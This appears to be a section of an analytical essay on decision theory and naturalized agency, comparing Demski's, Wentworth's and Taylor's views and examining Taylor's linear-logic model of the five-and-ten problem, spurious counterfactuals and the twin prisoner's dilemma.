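Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, posted on LessWrong on 27 February 2026, also discusses how description relates to advice, though not in reply to Wentworth. It mainly defends updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it observed anything. Demski distinguishes three views of what decision theory is for: giving good advice, designing procedures that choose well, and understanding agency as something found in nature. Wentworth's approach is closest to the third, which Demski also calls descriptive, though he adds that what it describes includes goals and purposes.

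When he takes the designer's view, Demski defines a decision problem as a function from a decision procedure to a world. The function can run the procedure in various situations and use the outputs, but it has no access to the source code. The twin dilemma fits this definition easily. It runs one procedure twice in the same situation, so a procedure that cooperates gets 3 each time and one that defects gets 1. A designer can see that cooperating is better without knowing how the procedure works inside, which supports the objection that only functional behaviour matters.

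*Coherent Care* also groups decisions into one agent in a different way, by shared purpose. Demski notes that the parts of an animal mostly serve common ends. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, for example, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Since an agent's parts don't usually fight each other, he argues, good advice shouldn't set them against each other. By one test he considers, decision-makers are in conflict if some alternative would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. If each twin counts as a separate decision-maker, mutual defection fails this test because both would do better by cooperating. Mutual cooperation passes because neither twin could get more than 3 without the other getting less.

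This test of what counts as one agent looks too generous, since two strangers who cooperate for a single round would also pass it. Demski treats it as only one option. He also sketches a version in which one agent's decisions share an uncertainty about what is worth caring about, even if their beliefs about it differ, but he says he hasn't fully worked it out. It is unclear whether two selfish twins would have a shared purpose in his sense. Each wants to maximize "my payoff", but the phrase refers to a different payoff for each twin.

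## Taylor's alternative: starting from the agent's own point of view

Taylor's comment on Wentworth's post starts from the point of view of an agent who can say "my payoff". In her reading, Wentworth relates two third-person descriptions. An observer looks at running code and asks whether "it maximizes payoff" is a valid summary of what the processor does. Taylor wanted both the high-level and low-level descriptions to be in the first person, so that even the physics would describe the world as the agent encounters it.

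Taylor begins with the standard theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In this theory, an agent with several options, each with various possible outcomes, takes the one with the best average result. She points out that the theory already assumes a "you" who has the options. Applying it to another agent requires guessing what that agent expects from each of its actions. She considers the conditions of rationality first-personal too, because they specify what an agent with a given perspective must believe to be consistent.

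Decision problems are worded in the same way. In the five-and-ten problem, "you" are in a room, and "the" table is presumably the one in front of you. Stating that you can take either bill already assumes an agent who can choose. Demski and Garrabrant thought a theory should explain this hidden assumption, whereas Taylor accepts it and asks what kind of physics would be compatible with it.

That is her version of naturalization, the task of fitting a problem about choices into a world where the agent is a physical thing. Taylor thinks this is hard and perhaps impossible if physics is third-personal, because one has to find a "you" with options in a description that contains neither. It may be possible if physics is first-personal too.

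### Whether physics has a point of view

The premise about physics is the least obvious of these, and Taylor gives two reasons for it. If physical things are perceptible, they must have some relation to someone's observations. If they are causes in the sense used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who analyses causation through interventions, they must also have some relation to interventions, which people produce by acting.

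The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people can test a theory by observation without the theory being about observation. An astronomer learns about a star from the light in her telescope, but her theory is about plasma. In a longer post on free will and physics, Taylor imagines an agent that can drop an object from any height and read a camera's record of the fall. If constant gravity fails for some height, the agent can find out by choosing that height, but it can't test gravity beyond these drops. Taylor accepts this limit and allows agents to believe in things they can't test. She claims only that the conditions for refuting a hypothesis specify whatever part of its meaning can be made precise. That is a reasonable view of meaning, but it leaves open whether the rest of physics depends on an agent's point of view.

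The second reason makes causation depend on what an agent can do. Taylor's example is the hypothesis that a match will light if struck. Only an agent who can strike the match can refute this if it is false. But it would be odd if striking matches stopped causing fire for someone whose hands were full. Taylor could appeal to what some other agent might do, but then the perspective would no longer be any particular agent's. Pearl's interventions also don't need an agent. Formally, an intervention sets one variable in a model and removes the influences that normally determine it, and a falling rock could do this as well as a hand could.

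According to Nautilus, the philosopher Christian List cites the theory developed by Pearl and others for the view that the concept of cause doesn't exist in basic physical law. Taylor might welcome this, since it suggests that causation comes in only with something like agency. But if basic laws don't involve causes, her second reason doesn't apply to them, and they are the laws that seem to threaten free choice. List's own solution is that a person's decision can be open at a higher level of description even if physics settles everything at the lower one. Both levels are third-personal, so if he is right, naturalization doesn't need a first-person physics.

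A reader of one of Taylor's follow-up posts objected that the third-person view overrides the first-person one, just as a bank statement overrides a feeling of being rich. Taylor replied that every third-person view is really someone's first-person view from another time and place. She argued that whether a choice is already settled depends on the standpoint, much as an object's speed depends on the frame of reference. The reader answered that some things in relativity, such as the speed of light, don't depend on the frame, so Taylor needed a separate reason to think that determinism depends on the standpoint. She didn't give one that would persuade a doubter, but said that she had set out a metaphysics in which nobody had found a contradiction and had never claimed to prove it.

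*Decisions are not about changing the world* takes the opposite approach. It argues that physics doesn't allow agents to change the world by deciding, and that what feels like choosing is learning which possible world one lives in. A twin who cooperates learns that she is in a world where both twins cooperate. This view fits easily with third-person physics, but it is less helpful to a twin who hasn't decided yet, because she can't yet use what she will learn by deciding.

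### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied that the comment had helped him understand much of Taylor's other writing, and he called her aim "a beautiful vision". But he also said that the first-personal character of rationality was largely what he had been trying to get rid of.

He was looking for a third-person interpretation of probability. Frequentism identifies probability with how often something happens over many trials. Its strict form qualifies because anyone can count the trials, but he thought it too narrow for most uses, since many events happen only once. In the looser form, "we" imagine what would happen if a single event were repeated many times, and he didn't consider that truly third-personal.

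Wentworth had also begun to think about grounding utility maximization in selection processes, which he expected to take months. In biology, for example, if some bacteria reproduce faster than others, an observer will eventually find mostly fast reproducers, and can describe them as maximizing reproduction without considering a bacterium's point of view. This could help with a gap in his proposal, which needs someone to specify what the agent maximizes.

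For the twins, however, the result would depend on how their programs were selected. Suppose programs multiply in proportion to their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If each program always plays against its own copy, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 1, so cooperators take over. If programs meet at random in a mixed population, defectors do better and take over. An observer could explain either outcome, but a twin would still have to decide whether her program's history gives her a reason to cooperate or defect.

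### An agent that believes it runs on a computer

Taylor calls her wider view a "critical agential" account. It is agential because it starts with an agent that observes, thinks and acts, and critical because the agent's beliefs are conjectures it may have to give up. Decision theorists usually start with physics, use it to define the consequences of actions, and then define an agent as something that picks actions for their consequences. Taylor reverses the order, defining consequences in terms of agency and physics in terms of consequences.

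An agent that believes "I will take the $5" can make this false by taking the $10, so the statement can't be a law from the agent's point of view. The same applies to "I will do whatever this function outputs" if the agent can compute the function first. But the agent can find out whether "if I take the $10, I will get $10" is false by taking the $10. It can therefore have meaningful beliefs about both bills, although it will test only one of them.

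To bring in the agent's own body, Taylor defines what it means to "effectively run on" a computer *C*. An agent's belief that it effectively runs on *C* would be false if some policy it could adopt would make its actions or observations differ from *C*'s at some time. The definition allows for more than one computer, so an agent with two identical instances can believe that it runs on both without first establishing whether an outside observer should draw one boundary or two.

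The agent can't create a contradiction by simulating *C* and then doing the opposite, because by the time it has simulated *C* up to a given moment, that moment has passed. A faster computer outside could announce the result early, but the announcement would be part of *C*'s input, so the computer would have to predict the effect of its own announcement before making it. Taylor concludes that if free choice and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent knows.

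The twins now cooperate. If I cooperate, so does *C*, and so does the other computer, because it started in the same state, follows the same rules and has received the same input. I then get 3. If I defect, both computers defect and I get 1. Taylor's agent considers changing "my action", whereas a CDT agent considers changing only the act of *C*.

She calls this method subjective implication decision theory, and it has some of EDT's faults. Taylor confirmed that her agent would pay in the case of the trading agent and the scandal, usually known as XOR blackmail. The method also has trouble with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,995 on average.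 After seeing heads, Taylor's agent refuses because paying would just cost it $10. She suspected that the remedy was to stop picturing an agent as a single life with one sequence of observations and actions, but she hadn't worked this out.

### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

Another of Taylor's posts describes a robot that learns that its source code is *A*, takes action *X*, and later confirms by simulation that *A* outputs *X*. When it acted, it felt that it could have taken *Y* instead. But if it had taken *Y* with the same code, *A* would have output *Y*, which contradicts the fact that *A* outputs *X*. Taylor calls this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual, and FDT requires it. She doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, because reasoning about a contradictory world eventually exposes the contradiction.

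Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, propose a similar requirement, that a model of an agent include every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about itself, but exclude events the agent considers impossible. A model of a robot that is certain what *A* outputs would have to exclude the world Taylor objects to.

Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the agent is unsure what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each option and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. After acting, it knows what it did, so every "if" statement about an option it didn't take is trivially true. The drawback is that an option can be possible from one agent's point of view but ruled out from the point of view of another that knows more,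 so one agent can't easily judge whether another chose well.

The second alternative is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken *Y*, it would have had different code, perhaps *B*, and would have seen *B* when it looked. This avoids a contradiction, but it makes what the robot sees depend on what it does afterwards. The robot also has to imagine a past in which the programmers wrote *B*.

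Demski objected that this past might be very different. Suppose an agent has learned over a long life that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine having a program that would turn right despite this experience. The most likely worlds containing such a program may be strange, and in some of them turning right might yield 100. The agent could then turn right because doing so works well for an imaginary agent in luckier circumstances.

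Taylor agreed that this was a problem but thought logical counterfactuals were worse, because they require supposing that a program built to maximize payoff turns right when left is obviously better. It is easier to imagine that the program wasn't a maximizer. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it. Another commenter suggested imagining a program exactly like *A* except that it outputs *Y* in this one situation, and Taylor accepted this as one way to fill in the details. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but one must still explain why the programmers would have added the exception.

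### The five-and-ten problem in linear logic

When she wrote about the robot, Taylor preferred policy-dependent source code. She moved back towards nonrealism after modeling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. While ordinary logic lets one reuse a premise freely, formulas in linear logic behave like resources, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006), and using one in a proof consumes it unless it carries a special mark that permits reuse.

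Taylor's introductory example is a vending machine. The rule "$1 → CandyBar" means that one can turn a dollar into a candy bar, after which the dollar is gone. The machine may also offer "$1 → Gumball", but a customer with one dollar can use only one of the rules. Choices are similar, since taking one bill uses up the opportunity to take the other. The simplest version of the problem has two rules:

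- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10

The symbol ⊗ means having both things together. The agent begins with one Start and looks for a proof that gets it to End with as much money as possible. A proof here is also a plan of action, so the best proof uses TakeTen and the agent takes the $10.

This is trivial because the agent isn't yet part of the world. Taylor therefore adds a machine *M*, the program that produces the agent's action. Each act now also yields a token recording what the agent did, and two further rules connect the tokens to the machine:

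- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
- MachineFive: ITookFive → *M* returns "Five"
- MachineTen: ITookTen → *M* returns "Ten"

Together, the last two rules express the belief "my source code is *M*". The agent can't use MachineTen until it has the token ITookTen, and it can get that token only by taking the $10. So it learns what *M* returns by acting, and can't use these rules to predict its action and then do something else. If *M* never finishes, the agent never acts and never gets a token.

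Taylor notes that this would fail if *M* had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run *M* for that long and find out its action in advance. The restriction is significant because most real decisions have deadlines.

The rule that things get used up does not apply to the tokens or the facts about *M*, so they can be reused. In the twin case, an instance that cooperates learns that *M* returns "Cooperate". Since its twin also runs *M*, the instance can conclude that the twin cooperates too.

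The model also makes nonrealism more precise. Only one Start exists, so the agent can carry out TakeFive or TakeTen but not both, and Taylor infers that there can't be a fact about what happens in each case. But the rules for building proofs allow a proof for either action. She compares the logic to the territory and the proof system to a map, which can include both actions even though the agent will take only one.

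The division is less sharp than she suggests. Linear logic has a second kind of "and", written &, for cases like a set menu that lets a diner choose soup or salad. From Start one can prove (End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10), so a single formula can represent both options as available before the agent acts. Once the agent has used Start, it can no longer derive either, which agrees with Taylor's claim that the alternatives exist only for someone who hasn't chosen yet.

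### Spurious counterfactuals

A spurious counterfactual is a claim that an option would turn out badly, which holds only because the agent won't take that option. The proof that led Demski and Garrabrant's program to take the $5 relied on one. In Taylor's model, suppose the agent somehow becomes certain that *M* returns "Five". If it then took the $10, it could use MachineTen to prove that *M* returns "Ten", contradicting what it was certain of. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent gets $1,000,000. An agent that maximizes what it can prove it will get therefore takes the $10, so its certainty that *M* returns "Five" can't have been correct.

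The same argument works in reverse, though Taylor doesn't mention this. An agent certain that *M* returns "Ten" could prove that taking the $5 implies a contradiction, and therefore that it yields $1,000,000, so it would take the $5. So the agent can't be correctly certain of either action, even the sensible one.

People don't seem to be like this. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) examines "happy" cases, in which someone predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. Most people offered the two bills would predict that they'd take the $10, and then take it. Taylor could reply that her argument concerns proof, whereas these people are only very confident. That reply may work for people, but a simple program might be able to prove what it will do, and it would then have a reason to do something else.

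### What linear logic adds

One commenter asked what linear logic was for. Taylor had acknowledged that the solution to spurious counterfactuals was already known, and linear logic seemed to the commenter to be just a way of writing down a model of the world. The commenter thought its restriction on reusing facts was, if anything, a hindrance. An agent facing a good predictor has to use the fact about its program's output twice, once for the prediction and once for its own act. Taylor's model allows this only because she exempts such facts from the restriction.

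Taylor replied that the five-and-ten problem is difficult even without spurious counterfactuals, because CDT and EDT have known problems with it and the alternatives have not been fully formalized. She compared her model with modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory in which an agent chooses by searching for proofs about its actions. Her model doesn't need an infinite search, handles multi-step decisions more neatly, and can be used by an agent that doesn't know its own code. She also thought each step of her model was naturally motivated, whereas it was unclear why an agent should search for the "if" statements that modal UDT uses.

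But Taylor described the result as a derivation of similar conclusions, so the advantage is mainly explanatory. In a later discussion, she said the core problem was finding a well-defined framework in which an agent has choices and also believes they match a particular machine's output. Her model provides such a framework for the five-and-ten problem. It doesn't show that physics is first-personal, because Taylor includes the options from the start as the rules TakeFive and TakeTen.

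Taylor later said, when asked, that she still endorsed the linear logic post. She recommended the critical agential account as a general framework, though she called it underspecified or problematic in places, and said that policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had thought. She has continued to list decision theory and naturalized agency among her interests, but none of her LessWrong posts from June 2024 to January 2026 has linear logic, counterfactuals or the five-and-ten problem in its title.
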